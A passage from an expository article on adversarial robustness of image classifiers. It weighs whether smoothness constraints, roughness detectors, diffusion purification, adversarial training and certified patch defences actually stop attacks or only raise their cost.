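Whether a smooth pattern fools the classifier depends on how strongly the classifier responds to it, so the number of available patterns alone doesn't show that any of them works. Let $m$ be the gap between the correct answer's score and a wrong answer's score, and let $v$ be the gradient of that gap. For small changes, the smallest change that closes the gap has size about $m/\lVert v\rVert$. If the attacker may use only smooth patterns, the size is about $m/\lVert Pv\rVert$, where $Pv$ is the part of $v$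 that those patterns can reproduce.

When Guo, Frank and Weinberger restricted an attack on ResNet-50 to 2,352 coarse patterns, it needed a change only about 1.6 times as large as an unrestricted attack did. If the network were equally sensitive to every pattern, the change would have to be $\sqrt{150{,}528/2{,}352} = 8$ times as large. This suggests that coarse patterns account for nearly 40% of the network's squared sensitivity, although they make up only 1.6% of the dimensions. That is plausible because photographs consist mostly of coarse patterns and a classifier has to respond to them. For the same reason, a filter that removed every coarse perturbation would also remove most of the photograph.

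Detectors that measure roughness constrain attackers even less. The detector that compares blocks of an image calculates 192 TV scores, one for each of 64 blocks in three channels. An attacker who kept all 192 scores unchanged could generally still make small changes in at least 150,336 independent directions. In practice, the attacker only has to keep the scores below a limit.

### Larger, more visible or less reliable attacks

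A defender might reply that smoothness still forces attackers to make larger changes, which people can notice more easily and which may work less often. The evidence supports the claim that the changes are larger. Besides the factor of 1.6 on ResNet-50, low-frequency attacks on BlurNet's blurring layers changed the images nearly three times as much as ordinary attacks did.

However, larger changes aren't necessarily visible. The smooth attack on ResNet-50 typically changed each value by about 2 steps out of 255, whereas Sharma and colleagues noticed smooth perturbations at a budget of 16 steps. Stickers and patches are already visible, so a stronger pattern inside one reveals the attack only if it looks stranger than the original. The extra size matters most when the changes are already almost large enough for people to notice, which is more likely with a robust classifier.

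Switching to low frequencies raised the attacker's best success rate against BlurNet's 5-by-5 filter from 47.5% to 75%. Against the 7-by-7 filter, it lowered the rate from 30% to 20%, although an even coarser pattern brought it up to 35%.

Carlini and Wagner tested the broader idea that a classifier is harder to attack when its input has fewer dimensions. They gave a simple network only the first 25 of 784 principal components of each handwritten digit. Attacks then had to change the image nearly three times as much as when the network received all the components. But almost any ordinary convolutional network was still harder to attack, and applying the same restriction to a convolutional network brought no improvement.

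### Stopping an attack and raising its cost

A defence stops an attack on a particular image if no perturbation within the budget works. If one exists but takes longer to find, the defence has only slowed the attack. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack shouldn't count as robustness, because a model is no more robust when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

That is the right standard for deciding whether a safe answer exists, but computing time can matter in practice. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that used about 2,000 GPU hours against a diffusion purifier and worked no better than random noise. A second attack succeeded against a weaker purifier with nine denoising steps. It ran on two GPUs for two days and started from 64 images, so it used about 1.5 GPU hours per image. That could deter someone who wants to alter thousands of different photographs,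 but it would hardly deter someone who designs one patch and prints it many times.

Attacks also take less computing time as attackers get better tools. Kassis and colleagues made their attack up to 41 times faster by processing random samples in parallel and stopping as soon as it succeeded. The defender, meanwhile, has to purify every image, whether or not it was attacked. DiffPure takes 17 seconds per ImageNet photograph, so purifying a million photographs takes about 4,700 hours.

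A defence that increases the smallest change needed to fool a network lasts longer than one that only slows the search for that change, because faster software can't reduce the minimum. If the minimum exceeds the attacker's budget, the attack fails. Adversarial training achieves this for some images. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the results of one such method, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the newer networks in Wesego and Rooshenas's comparison kept about 65%. These newer networks are only about 88% accurate on clean images, compared with 95%, and they protect mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training.

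Certified defences offer a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has tried. To certify an image against patches, Chiang and colleagues let every pixel in the patch take any value from black to white and calculate the possible range of each of the network's outputs. If the correct answer always has the highest score, the image is safe from every pattern in that position, whether smooth or rough. They repeat the calculation for every possible position, and a 42-by-42-pixel patch has 33,489 of them in a 224-by-224-pixel image. The calculated ranges are wider than the real ones, so the method fails to certify some images that are safe from every patch.
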